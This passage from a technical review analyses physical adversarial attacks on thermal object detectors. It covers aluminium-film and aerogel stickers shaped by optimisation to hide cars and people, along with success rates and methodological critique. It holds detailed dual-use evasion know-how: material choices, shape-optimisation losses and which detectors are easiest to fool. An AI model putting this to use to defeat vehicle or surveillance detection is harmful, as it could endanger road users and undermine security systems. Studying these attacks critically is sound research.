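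The result changes a great deal with the surroundings:

| Surroundings | Painted body appears at | Film appears at | Film compared with body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 K (a warm wall) | 302.1 K | 309.0 K | 7 K warmer |
| 300 K | 300.0 K | 300.0 K | no difference |
| 290 K | 298.1 K | 291.0 K | 7 K colder |
| 250 K (a cold, clear sky) | 291.9 K | 256.5 K | 35 K colder |

The film acts mostly as a mirror for its surroundings. Its apparent temperature is close to theirs in every row, while the painted body stays closer to its own 300 kelvin. Subtracting the film's radiation from the body's gives a formula for the contrast:

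M_body − M_film = (0.8 − 0.1) σ (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

The first bracket is the difference in emissivity, which the attacker sets by choosing the sticker's material. The second compares the car with its surroundings. It changes sign when the surroundings are warmer than the car, so a sticker that looked dark now looks bright.

For small temperature differences around 300 kelvin, the contrast is roughly 0.7 times the difference between the car and its surroundings, so a 10-degree difference gives a contrast of about 7 degrees. The FLIR camera used for the public street images has a noise level below 0.06 degrees, more than a hundred times smaller than that contrast. A detector probably needs a contrast much larger than the noise level, but the sticker can show up without a freezing sky.

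The film and the paint may differ in temperature because the film radiates less, which may slow heat loss from the panel underneath, and because the two surfaces absorb different shares of the sunlight. But the film's emissivity is so low that its own temperature has little effect on the image. If the film warms by one degree, its apparent temperature rises by only about a tenth of a degree, compared with about nine tenths when the surroundings warm as much.

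### Which has the larger effect?

Zhu and colleagues considered low-emissivity materials for the aerogel shirt and gave priority to temperature control, because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature but only in proportion to emissivity. They also noted that aluminium oxidises easily.

Emitted radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, but an attacker can change a surface's emissivity much more than its temperature. Cooling a surface from 300 to 290 kelvin reduces the radiation it emits by 13 percent. Covering it with aluminium film reduces it by nearly 90 percent, though reflections replace much of that. In surroundings at 290 kelvin, an attacker would have to cool the painted panel by almost 9 degrees to match the film's apparent temperature. Under the 250 kelvin sky, they would have to cool it by 42 degrees, to −15 °C, which is far colder than the cooling paste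 at 24 °C.

Heating still has one advantage over a passive film, which always appears at a temperature between those of the car and the surroundings, whatever the film's emissivity. A heater can go above both, so it can make a visible mark even when the car and everything around it are at 300 kelvin.

Because the film acts like a mirror, pieces of the same film can also look different on one car. A piece on the roof reflects the sky, while one on the door reflects the road, a wall or the next car. On a clear day, the first would appear near 256 kelvin and the second near 291, based on the table. The random grey values in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues cover part of this difference without calculating the reflections. Their real tests included an underground car park, where there is no sky to reflect. By the same equation, the stickers there could stand out only if the cars were at a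 different temperature from the walls, floor and ceiling.

### Does the contrast survive a change in temperature?

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for emissivity in *MEC-Patch*. They argue that temperature depends on sunlight, wind and the state of the object, while emissivity is a property of the material, so a change in the weather should make the whole pattern brighter or darker but leave the relative contrast between its parts unchanged. They calculate the radiation from each material as ε σ T⁴, which includes only the radiation the material emits.

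By this calculation, an aluminium patch with an emissivity of 0.15 always sends out 83 percent less radiation than a ceramic one with an emissivity of 0.90. The difference is much smaller once reflections are included. If both materials are at 300 kelvin and the surroundings are at 290, the aluminium sends out only about 10 percent less, and if the surroundings are also at 300 kelvin, there is no difference.

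Huang and colleagues reason that a vehicle's own emission outweighs its reflections because the vehicle is usually warmer than its surroundings. This is right for paint or ceramic, but the aluminium in the example reflects about five times as much infrared radiation as it emits. Their claim about constant relative contrast would hold if the temperatures of the car and its surroundings always rose by the same factor, but a running engine or a passing cloud can change one without the other.

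The tests were simulations that left out reflections, so the patches may have looked more distinct than they would on a street. The more modest part of the argument, that an emissivity pattern needs no power and its edges stay in place, is sound.

### One grey level and an outline

A computer designing a printed sheet of 100 by 100 small squares can adjust 30,000 numbers, because each square has its own amount of red, green and blue. With aluminium film, it can adjust only the outline, size and position, because the film appears in the thermal image as a single shade of grey that depends on the weather and surroundings.

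According to Chen and colleagues, passive materials of this kind offer only two or three shades, so a pattern that works in the computation with smooth shading may fail when it is made into a sticker.

Using more materials gives the sticker more shades. Huang and colleagues divide a round patch into rings and sectors, like a dartboard, and choose a material for each section. In surroundings at 290 kelvin, materials with emissivities of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9 on a 300 kelvin car would appear at about 292, 295 and 299 kelvin, giving three usable greys within the 10 kelvin difference between the car and its surroundings. Unlike printed tones in even light, these greys become more alike as the car cools, and they can't be told apart when it reaches the temperature of its surroundings.

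The nearest equivalent to printing is a metasurface, a very thin layer covered with structures smaller than the wavelength of the radiation. Chu and colleagues explain that the shape and size of these structures determine how strongly the surface emits, and that this emissivity can vary across the surface. In principle, an attacker could use this to draw a thermal picture with many shades. Chen and colleagues have built a patch of 24 cells with electrically switchable emissivity. Both the metasurface and the patch need specialised manufacturing, while the aluminium stickers cost about 20 US cents each.

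## How is the shape of an infrared sticker computed?

When a sticker has a single shade of grey, the computer has to turn the detector's gradients into movements of the sticker's edge, which is harder than using them to adjust colours.

A small change in colour slightly changes every pixel in the coloured area, but a small change in outline changes a pixel only if the edge crosses that pixel's centre. Suppose the film has a grey value of 0.2 and the car around it 0.8. If the edge moves by a hundredth of a pixel, it usually crosses no centre, so the image stays the same and the derivative is zero. When the edge does cross a centre, that pixel jumps from 0.8 to 0.2, and the derivative doesn't exist. The derivative therefore can't show which way to move the edge.

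A renderer can avoid the jump by mixing the two greys in pixels that the sticker partly covers:

g = c · g_film + (1 − c) · g_car

Here c is the covered share of the pixel, from 0 to 1. Moving the edge by a hundredth of a pixel now changes g by 0.006, so there is a usable derivative. It comes only from the pixels along the edge, so the computer can use it to improve an existing outline but not to determine whether a hole in the middle or a second sticker elsewhere would work better.

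### A mask that clumps together

*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, the 2023 work on aerogel patches, avoids outlines at first and lets every pixel vary. It builds the attacked image from a mask M:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x̂

x is the thermal photograph and x̂ is the uniform grey of the aerogel. In the finished mask, each pixel should be 1 (covered) or 0 (bare), but during the calculation it can have any value in between, so the program can use ordinary gradients. The camouflage method FCA has almost the same formula, but there the mask stays fixed and the colours change.

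The program starts with random mask values on the target and lowers the highest confidence score among the detector's boxes. With no other terms in the loss, the result is a scatter of dots resembling a QR code, which nobody could cut out as one piece. The researchers therefore added two terms:

L = L_attack + λ₁ L_binary + λ₂ L_agg

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count. L_binary penalises the sum of the mask values, which keeps the patch small, and it pulls every value above a threshold towards 1. L_agg, the aggregation regularisation, rewards covered pixels that have covered neighbours. It borrows a measure from the study of networks, the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of a person's friends who also know each other. For each pixel, the program examines the ring of eight pixels around it:

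C = (1/56) Σ K_j α_j

K_j is the number of other pixels in the ring that neighbour j touches, which is 2 for a corner and 4 for a side. α_j is the mask value of neighbour j multiplied by the average value of the pixels it touches. C is 24/56 (0.43) for a pixel deep inside a patch, 12/56 (0.21) for one on a straight edge, and 0 for an isolated pixel. L_agg is the negative of the average of C times the mask value, so it is lowest for compact shapes with little edge.

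These constraints made the attack slightly weaker. In simulations, the scattered dots hid everyone YOLOv3 had detected before the attack. Adding L_binary lowered the attack success rate to 99.6 percent, and adding L_agg lowered it to 93.6 percent. The aggregation score rose from 0.006 to 0.47. The printed formula can't produce a value that high, so the researchers probably reported the score on a different scale.

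They also tested how much the outline and the position each contribute. The computed outline at random positions hid 60 percent of the people, and simple shapes such as squares and triangles at the computed position hid 54 percent. With neither the computed outline nor the computed position, the rate was zero. Position therefore mattered about as much as outline, at least for people.

In physical tests, the patch hid a person in 95 percent of video frames from the front at 4 metres, 83 percent from 30 degrees to the side and 77 percent from 6 metres. The patch took half an hour to make, while the aerogel shirt took about ten hours.

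In the vehicle test, the researchers attacked Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that can draw tilted boxes, which they used to detect vehicles in aerial images. They filmed a vehicle with a patch beside one without. Their published examples show angles of 0 and 90 degrees at 2 metres, and 0 degrees at 2.5 metres. The detector missed the vehicle with the patch in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8 percent.

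That rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 750 of them contain much less information than 750 separate photographs. The experiment also used model vehicles and did not include a patch of arbitrary shape for comparison. Zhu and colleagues ran the published code and found that it computes a new pattern for every image. An attacker can't replace the stickers on a car each time the camera moves, so a practical attack needs one set that works from all sides.

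Chen and colleagues have another way of dealing with mask values between 0 and 1. Their software gives each point of the pattern a probability for each of two states, dark or bright, adds random noise g, and calculates

y₁ = exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ) / [exp((log π₀ + g₀)/τ) + exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ)]

π₀ and π₁ are the two probabilities, and τ controls how sharp the choice is. At their setting of 0.1, y₁ is usually very close to 0 or 1 but still has a derivative. The program rounds y₁ when it draws the image and ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. It starts with a coarse pattern of 8 by 6 blocks and refines the edges afterwards, which also discourages scattered dots. Chen and colleagues developed this method on images of pedestrians.

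### The shadow of a 3D mesh

Zhu and colleagues wanted their stickers to work from all sides, so they began with a 3D model of the car. Existing 3D car models have visible-light colours, so they photographed a Mercedes with a thermal camera while its engine was running. They unfolded the model's surface into a flat sheet and divided it into areas such as the roof and doors. They then cropped the thermal photographs and pasted them onto the matching areas.

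Zhu and colleagues describe this procedure in more detail in their later work on the aerogel coat. Where one photograph shows only part of an area, they stitch several together, then distort the result in Photoshop until it fits. For the coat, they made four versions of the texture, for day and night, indoors and outdoors. Such a texture gives each spot the same grey value from every direction, so any reflections in the photographs stay fixed when the simulated camera moves.

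The stickers come from other 3D objects. Each sticker has its own mesh, a surface made of small flat faces that the computer can push and pull into shape. The program casts the shadow of this mesh onto a plane, and the shadow's outline becomes the sticker's outline:

S = Ω(M_adv, φ)

M_adv is the mesh, φ is the angle of the shadow, and Ω is the operation that draws the shadow as a uniform dark area whose grey value matches the thermal appearance of the aluminium film.

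If the computer could move every corner (vertex) of the mesh independently, the surface would grow many small peaks, and the shadow would be too jagged to cut. Zhu and colleagues therefore let it move only a set of control points. The displacement of each vertex is a weighted average of the displacements of these points:

Δv = Σ w_k Δc_k

Δv is the displacement of the vertex, Δc_k is the displacement of control point k, and w_k is the weight of that point. Each control point moves a whole region of the mesh, so neighbouring vertices move together.

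Four further terms in the loss keep the mesh smooth:

- L_norm compares the directions in which neighbouring faces point. It averages 1 minus the cosine of the angle between these directions, so two faces in the same plane add 0 and two that meet at a right angle add 1.
- L_edge is the average length of the edges, so it penalises long spikes.
- L_chamfer compares the mesh with a sphere. The program samples points on both surfaces, finds the nearest point on the other surface for each, and adds up the squared distances. This probably also stops L_edge from shrinking the mesh to almost nothing.
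- L_Laplace measures how far each vertex is from the average position of its neighbours, which is large for an isolated peak.

The program then pastes five shadows onto the car's texture, with one or two each on the door, roof, bonnet and rear. Zhu and colleagues chose these areas because they are fairly flat and easy to stick film on. At this point it also applies the random changes for Expectation over Transformation, which include noise in the pattern. PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, draws the car from different angles and distances, and Faster R-CNN processes the images. The total loss is

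L = f_obj + w₁ L_norm + w₂ L_edge + w₃ L_chamfer + w₄ L_Laplace

f_obj is the detector's confidence that the image contains an object, and the weights w₁ to w₄, chosen by trial, set how much smoothness counts. By the chain rule, the effect of a control point C on this confidence is

∂f_obj/∂C = ∂f_obj/∂I × ∂I/∂T × ∂T/∂V × ∂V/∂C

where I is the image, T is the car's texture and V stands for the vertices of the sticker's mesh. The detector and the renderer supply ∂f_obj/∂I and ∂I/∂T, as they do for a printed pattern. ∂T/∂V describes how the texture changes when a vertex moves the edge of the shadow, so the program has to draw the shadow with a soft edge, and ∂V/∂C contains the weights of the control points. The program updates the control points, the shadow angle and the position of each sticker together.

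This loss has no term for the area of the stickers, so only the edge and sphere terms limit their size, and they do so indirectly. Zhu and colleagues found that with the control points and smoothness terms, people rated the patterns as smoother and the stickers took less time to make. One sticker takes about 13 minutes.

### Outlines made from waves

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, compute the outline directly in two dimensions. They treat it as the path of a point that travels once around the patch and returns to its start:

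F(t) = Σ c_k e^{ikt}, for k from −K to K

F(t) is a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point, and t runs from 0 to 2π. The coefficient c₀ sets the centre of the patch, while c₁ and c₋₁ make an ellipse. Coefficients with k further from zero add finer bumps. The researchers used K = 6, so 13 complex coefficients, or 26 real numbers, describe the whole outline.

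The program turns the curve into pixels by calculating a winding number for each pixel. This is the number of full turns you would make if you stood on the pixel and watched a point travel once around the outline. It is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, where you would turn one way and then back again. The program approximates this number by adding up contributions from many sample points on the curve. The result changes smoothly near the edge, so it has a derivative.

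A curve may cross itself during the calculation. In a figure of eight, one loop has a winding number of 1 and the other −1. The program takes the absolute value and caps it at 1, so both loops count as part of the patch.

The loss is again a sum:

L = L_adv + L_area + 0.1 L_reg

L_adv sums −log(1 − s) over all the boxes the detector proposes for the person, where s is the confidence score. A box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1. L_area is the share of the mask that the patch fills, and L_reg penalises fine bumps that are large compared with the ellipse.

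Yong and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the 2024 car stickers, for reporting success at a single confidence threshold that favours the attack. In their simulations with YOLOv3, a 2023 patch with a spline outline hid about 95 percent of people at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10 percent at 0.6. The patch had lowered the confidence scores slightly, which was enough to count as success at the higher threshold. Yong and colleagues didn't test the mesh shadow method, and Zhu and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.6, so this result alone doesn't show that the car stickers are as sensitive to the threshold.

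For the physical test, Yong and colleagues cut the shape from fibreglass insulation with an aluminium foil surface. A person carried it while walking from 45 to 15 metres from the camera. The attack success rates were:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

In simulation, the patch lowered the detector's scores below 0.1 in the published examples. On a real person it rarely did, and it worked worst at close range, where Yong and colleagues think the detector captures stronger details of the body. This is still a fairly good result for an outline computed from a single photograph. But all their targets were people, and a car has different features for the detector to use.

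### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker can instead try many shapes and keep those that lower the detector's score. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have often used such searches because it is hard to compute gradients for the shape and placement of physical materials, but the searches limit attacks to simple shapes.

In an early example, Wei and colleagues made patches from warming and cooling pastes. They built each patch on a three-by-three grid whose squares are either filled or empty, which gives at most 512 combinations. They rejected arbitrary outlines partly because some are impossible to make with the pastes.

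The patch in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, by Hu and colleagues, uses a finer grid, six by six, whose blocks can have curved sides. Each side is a quadratic Bézier curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂

P₀ and P₂ are fixed corners of the grid, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the side. The computer moves P₁ inwards or outwards from the middle of the side by up to 45 percent of a cell's width. The middle of the curve moves half as far as P₁, so a side can bulge by at most 22.5 percent of a cell's width. This limit stops neighbouring blocks from colliding. The computer also selects which of the 36 blocks to use.

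Hu and colleagues optimise the pattern with a particle swarm, which moves 50 candidate designs through the space of possible shapes. Each move combines the candidate's previous movement with a pull towards its own best result and the group's best. The program scores every candidate on the whole set of images, with random distortions, and keeps the best design after ten rounds. Because the scoring covers all the images, the result is a universal patch, one pattern for all the people instead of a new one for each image.

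In simulation, the patch hid 62 percent of people from YOLOv3. A random search through the same kind of shapes hid 55 percent, so most of the effect came from the choice of curved blocks and relatively little from the particle swarm. The attack was much less effective against DETR, a transformer, where a pattern computed specifically for that model hid only 20 percent of people.

The physical version, made from cooling patches at about 24 °C, had a 92.6 percent success rate against YOLOv3 in 232 images taken from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. It did better than in simulation, which is unusual. The physical test probably presented easier cases, since the detector missed every person at distances up to 6 metres. Hu and colleagues, too, tested their patch only on people.

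Huang and colleagues designed their dartboard patch for vehicles but tested it only in simulation. The search sets the patch's position, two numbers that define its round or oval outline, and a material for each section. A section can't be halfway between aluminium and ceramic, so the choice of material has no gradient. They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which compares patches on attack success, inconspicuousness and area, and looks for those where improving one would make another worse. During the search, it adjusts how often it uses each simulated scene according to the detector's confidence there.

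### Does searching in 3D find better outlines?

Zhu and colleagues hoped that searching a higher-dimensional space would produce better stickers than drawing the outline in two dimensions. In their simulation, the mesh shadows hid the car from Faster R-CNN in 96 percent of views, compared with 15 and 20 percent for two older methods. They suggest that the older methods did worse because one doesn't allow the outline to overlap itself and the other doesn't allow the patch to split into pieces. A mesh needs neither constraint, so they conclude that using one lets them search a larger space.

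Every shadow is a flat shape that a computer could also describe directly in two dimensions, so using a 3D mesh doesn't make any new sticker shapes possible. It excludes some, because a mesh in one piece always casts a shadow in one piece, so the sticker still can't split into separate parts. The control points and smoothness terms restrict the outline further.

The mesh has an advantage over a simple outline because its shadow remains a clearly defined area even when the mesh folds over itself. But the Fourier method achieves the same in two dimensions by taking the absolute value of the winding number.

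The extra dimension might still make the search easier. Many different meshes project to the same outline, which could give the computer more ways to continue when it gets stuck. Searches do seem to get stuck, since *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) reports that its shape search often ends with several different outlines that work about equally well. But this benefit of a mesh is speculative, and the comparison by Zhu and colleagues can't confirm it.

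The 15 percent in that comparison belongs to the 2023 aerogel method, which did worse than randomly shaped stickers, which scored 18 percent. An optimised patch should do better than random shapes, so this one was probably badly matched to the test. Its creators had designed it for one image at a time, whereas Zhu and colleagues optimised their stickers for views from all around the car. Sticker size may also matter. When Yong and colleagues enlarged their patch from 0.2 to 1.0 times the person's height and width, the average fall in the detector's confidence rose from 0.20 to 0.78. A fair test of the 3D idea would keep the car model, the number of stickers (five), their total area and the viewing angles the same, and replace only the meshes with flat outlines such as Fourier shapes.

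The newer work also suggests that a larger space of shapes does not always lead to better results. Yong and colleagues found that more complex outlines helped up to a point. The average fall in confidence rose from 0.32 with K = 3 to 0.72 with K = 6, but only to 0.78 with K = 10. When Hu and colleagues replaced their quadratic curves with cubic ones, the success rate dropped from 62 to 41 percent, which they attribute to unstable bends and fragmented patches.

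A poor search is a more likely cause. Any quadratic curve can also be written as a cubic one, so the best cubic outline should be at least as good as the best quadratic one. The particle swarm, with 50 candidates and ten rounds, probably didn't find it. Yong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both had gradients to guide their search of the larger space. These gradients and the training on views from all around the car probably explain the success of the mesh shadows better than the third dimension does.

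## How well did infrared stickers hide real cars?

Zhu and colleagues tested their five computed stickers on a rendered car, then on heated scale models, and then on two real Mercedes. Each test used the same Faster R-CNN, which had an average precision of 0.92 for cars, and the same thresholds of 0.6 for confidence and 0.5 for overlap. The attack success rate (ASR) includes cars that the detector would have missed without stickers.

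Each test had two controls, a car without stickers and a car with stickers cut to random shapes:

| Test | No stickers | Random shapes | Computed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered car | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
| 1:24 model cars, heated with water | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |
| Real cars, engines running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |

The random shapes are the more informative control because they show the effect of aluminium film without an optimised outline. On the real cars, they raised the miss rate by less than 6 percentage points, while the computed shapes raised it by 91. Shiny patches in general therefore had little effect on the detector. With some of the older visible-light camouflage, however, an unoptimised busy pattern worked nearly as well as an optimised one.

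### From the rendered car to the car park

For the simulated test, the program rendered the car from 2,304 viewpoints, combining 18 directions, 16 pitch angles from level to straight overhead, and eight distances from 1 to 8 metres.

The scale models were three identical Mercedes, each about 19 centimetres long. Zhu and colleagues heated them with hot water to imitate a running engine and filmed them on a turntable, again from all sides and at angles up to directly overhead. Even without stickers, the detector missed the models nearly a fifth of the time. Hot water probably warms a small plastic or metal shell more evenly than an engine warms a car, which would remove some of the bright and dark areas the detector relies on.

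The researchers tested two real cars, one black and one white, in an open-air car park and an underground one on a sunny day of about 25 °C. They put the computed stickers, random stickers or nothing on the same car in turn. With a portable thermal camera, the FLIR T560, they recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each and extracted 3,688 frames. The success rate of 91.49 percent is for cars with their engines running, and it fell only slightly after the engines had been off for an hour. The detector also found the few other cars that were parked nearby or drove past during filming, so the scenes themselves were not causing the missed detections.

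The rate on the real cars was only 5 points lower than in the simulation, but the two tests covered different views. The camera in the car parks stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, roughly level with the car's roof. Street images taken from a vehicle show other cars from about the same height, which probably explains why the detector missed so few of the real cars without stickers. Zhu and colleagues tested the stickers from high above only in the simulation and on the models.

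The attackers also had unusually good information. They built the simulated car from photographs of a Mercedes A200L taken with a FLIR T560, then tested the stickers on the same type of car with the same type of camera. They say they chose this car because one of them owned it, and that their method works for any car. It may, but the experiment doesn't show whether stickers computed for a Mercedes would hide a van or work as well on a camera that converts radiation into grey values differently.

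### Six other detectors

To test transfer, Zhu and colleagues gave rendered images of the car to six detectors that had played no part in the computation. RetinaNet, SSD and YOLOv3 predict boxes in a single pass, Cascade R-CNN and Libra R-CNN are close relatives of Faster R-CNN, and Deformable DETR is a transformer. The table gives the share of cars each detector missed, including results for two older infrared methods from 2023:

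| Detector | No stickers | Random shapes | Aerogel method | Spline method | Computed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 2.10% | 18.26% | 14.97% | 20.06% | 96.31% |
| RetinaNet | 4.49% | 17.07% | 15.27% | 31.44% | 86.83% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 32.93% | 38.02% | 73.35% |
| Libra R-CNN | 16.47% | 28.74% | 27.54% | 33.23% | 79.04% |
| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 23.65% | 36.83% | 95.80% |
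| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 38.32% | 39.82% | 86.52% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 27.54% | 24.25% | 83.83% |

The success rates of 73 to 96 percent against the six other detectors look impressive, but these detectors also missed between 4 and 25 percent of the cars without stickers. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) proposes a stricter measure, the effective attack success rate. It takes the cars that the detector found without the attack and missed with it, subtracts any that it found only with the attack, and divides the result by the number it found without the attack. Cars that the detector missed both times cancel out, so the measure needs only two miss rates:

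Effective ASR = (m_s − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

Here m_s is the miss rate with stickers and m₀ the miss rate without them, for the same set of views. For Cascade R-CNN this gives (0.7335 − 0.1886) / (1 − 0.1886), or 67 percent. The other five range from 75 percent for Libra R-CNN to 95 percent for SSD. The correction barely changes the result for Faster R-CNN, which found nearly every car when the cars had no stickers. For the model cars, it lowers the rate from 85 to 81 percent.

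Even the corrected figures include the effect of having any film on the car. YOLOv3 missed 25 percent of the cars without stickers and 50 percent with random shapes, so the computed shapes added 37 points over random ones. They added 78 points for Faster R-CNN, the detector they were made for, and between 49 and 70 for the other five. The computed shapes therefore also worked against the other detectors, but with a smaller advantage over random ones.

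The stickers transferred worst to the two relatives of Faster R-CNN, where one would expect them to transfer best. SSD and YOLOv3 also missed many cars when the shapes were random, so part of the apparent transfer to them may come from a general weakness to unfamiliar patches. The fixed threshold may also contribute, because detectors assign confidence scores differently, and a threshold of 0.6 can be stricter for one than for another.

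This comparison seems to use fewer images than the full set of 2,304 views. Every rate in the table except 96.31 percent matches a whole number of images out of 334, to within a hundredth of a point. The 96.31 percent figure may come from the full set. With 334 independent images, a rate of 73 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the difference between RetinaNet and YOLOv3 is too small to be meaningful.

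The transfer test was entirely simulated, and this is its most important limit. A quick reader of the abstract could miss this, because it gives the transfer rates directly after the result for the real cars. For the frames from the car parks, Zhu and colleagues report only Faster R-CNN's results. It is therefore still unknown how well the stickers hide a real car from a detector that the attacker has no access to, which is the situation most attackers would face.

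### Was the comparison with older methods fair?

The two older methods in the table, both from 2023, are the aerogel method and a patch whose outline is a spline, a smooth curve through a set of movable points.

The aerogel method did worse than random shapes against five of the seven detectors, and the spline method did worse against two, so they almost certainly did not work as intended. Zhu and colleagues say that both methods fit one pattern to each image, so they had to extend the methods to a 3D car themselves. There is no reason to expect a pattern fitted to one view to work from the other side of the car, and a competing team's extension may not be the best one.

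The comparison shows that the older methods, as published, don't hide a car from all sides, but it isn't a fair test of flat outlines against mesh shadows.

Other researchers have had poor results with the spline patch. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own patch in simulated attacks on vehicles, using pairs of visible and thermal images. It hid 39 percent of the vehicles from Faster R-CNN in drone images but only 19 percent in mixed scenes such as snowfields, deserts and cities at night, close to the 20 percent in the car-sticker study. The spline patch also did badly at a threshold of 0.6 in the pedestrian test by Yong and colleagues, although they used it on one image at a time, as its designers intended. All three teams were promoting their own methods and had little reason to tune an old one. Still, the similar results suggest that a careless extension to 3D does not fully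 explain the 20 percent.

### How much can 3,688 frames prove?

The 3,688 frames from the car parks come from 30 videos, or about 123 per video, taken roughly one second apart. Frames that close together are too similar to count as independent tests.

The frames also cover three versions of the car (computed stickers, random stickers and none) with the engine on and off. If the researchers divided the videos evenly, each success rate comes from five videos and about 615 frames. The 0.66 percent miss rate without stickers would then be about four frames.

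Statisticians estimate how much such grouped data are worth with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per video, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same video, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With n = 615 and m = 123, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 615 frames to the equivalent of 47 independent ones. The margin of error for the 91 percent then grows from about 2 points to about 8. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 14 points. Nobody has published the real correlation, so these are illustrations, but they show that the decimals in 91.49 percent have no meaning.

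The 85-point difference between computed and random shapes is far too large to be due to chance. A more serious concern is that the two sets of stickers may have differed in more than outline. If the random pieces were smaller, or stuck in less important places, size or position would explain part of the difference. In the 2023 aerogel experiments on people, position mattered about as much as outline. Zhu and colleagues did not report testing the computed outlines in random positions, or random outlines in the computed positions, so their result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show which part of it causes the effect.

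Timing could also matter a little. The test used the same car for all three conditions, which removes differences between cars but meant filming the conditions one after another. During that time the sun moves and the bodywork warms up, which changes the contrast between film and paint. That change would have to be extremely large to explain a difference of 85 points.

The success rate also combines frames from the two car parks. The film should look quite different under an open sky and under a concrete ceiling, so a combined rate of 91 percent could mean about 91 percent in both places, or nearly 100 percent in one and considerably less in the other.

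The success rate also depends on the confidence threshold, a criticism Yong and colleagues make of the car-sticker study. With a person moving about 20 metres from the camera, their own patch succeeded in 98 percent of cases at a threshold of 0.7, 74 percent at 0.5 and 12 percent at 0.3. If the car stickers behave similarly, an operator could detect many of the hidden cars by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

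However, the same study contains evidence that an attack can do more than slightly lower Faster R-CNN's confidence. Yong and colleagues measured average precision over all thresholds, which stays the same if an attack lowers every score by the same amount. Their shapes reduced it from 1.0 to 0.21 for Faster R-CNN and to 0.30 for RetinaNet, but only to about 0.91 for YOLOv3. The test involved people and a different kind of outline, so it isn't conclusive for cars, but it suggests that the success on the real Mercedes may be partly due to the choice of an easily fooled detector. A graph of the success rate at every threshold, made from the existing frames, would answer the question directly.

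A high success rate per frame is also not the same as staying hidden. The detector still found the car with stickers in 8.5 percent of the frames. If its misses were independent, the chance of finding the car at least once in ten frames would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

or 59 percent. The real chance is lower because neighbouring frames are similar, and many systems ignore a single detection and wait for several in a row. But a guard's alarm that reacts to one box would be harder to evade than the 91 percent suggests. The overlap rule has a similar effect, because a box around only the front third of a car counts as a miss in the experiment and might still make a car brake.

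### Newer detectors and the missing replication

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the real-car experiment or a test of these stickers against a detector released in 2025 or 2026. The seven detectors in the study date from 2015 to 2021. Newer detectors may resist the stickers better, as DINO and GLIP did with visible-light camouflage.

The simulations by Huang and colleagues come closest to a test on newer thermal detectors, although they used a patch made of several materials. They computed patches on five detectors and tried each patch on the other four. These transferred patches had success rates of 49 to 63 percent against YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, but only 36 to 41 percent against YOLOv11, released in 2024. YOLOv11 was still vulnerable to an attacker with full access to it, since a patch computed on YOLOv11 itself hid 74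 percent of the vehicles.

Huang and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the transfer rates of the car stickers. A patch they computed on Faster R-CNN hid 59 percent of vehicles from YOLOv3, compared with 87 percent for the stickers. Many differences between the experiments could explain this gap. For example, Huang and colleagues used one patch rather than five stickers, and drone images rather than close views. But the car-sticker study used a single car model that filled much of the picture, which may have made transfer easier.

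*CDUPatch* (2025) describes a later attack that used coloured patches on vehicle roofs. The patches covered less than a third of the surface and were designed to affect visible and thermal images together. The newest detector in the study was YOLOv8, from 2023. Because these patches work through their colours, their results can't confirm or refute those of the aluminium film.

Zhu and colleagues later turned from cars to the aerogel coat. The coat worked against YOLOv9, a detector from 2024, which shows that designing a pattern on a 3D model can still work against a more recent network, at least for hiding people and with full access to the detector. To make the pattern transfer to other detectors, they used an ensemble attack, which optimises one pattern against several detectors at once. They had computed their 2024 car stickers on Faster R-CNN alone, so an ensemble might produce stickers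 that transfer better.

As a first check, Zhu and colleagues could run their existing 3,688 frames through current detectors and report the success rate for each video, car park and threshold. Testing another car would take more work because, although the stickers are quick to make, someone would have to photograph the car with a thermal camera and build its 3D model.

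## What do heat, weather, distance and viewing angle do to an infrared sticker?

A printed sticker keeps its colours whether the car is hot or cold. Aluminium film is less dependable, because its contrast with the paint depends on the temperature difference between the car and whatever the film reflects. The 91 percent success rate on the two Mercedes was measured on one sunny day at about 25 °C, when that difference was probably large, at least in the open-air car park.

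### Engine heat and cold garages

Zhu and colleagues also filmed the cars an hour after switching the engines off. The success rate of the computed stickers fell from 91.49 to 88.42 percent. The miss rate went from 6.21 to 5.72 percent with random shapes, and from 0.66 to 1.86 percent without stickers. The researchers suggest that the computed stickers did worse because the pattern was less clear without engine heat. The 3-point drop could also be due to chance, since the frames come from a handful of videos.

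There was little reason to expect a large drop. The engine mainly warms the bonnet, and most of the stickers were elsewhere. Thin panels also lose their extra heat quickly:

ΔT(t) = ΔT₀ · exp(−t / τ), where τ = ρ c d / h

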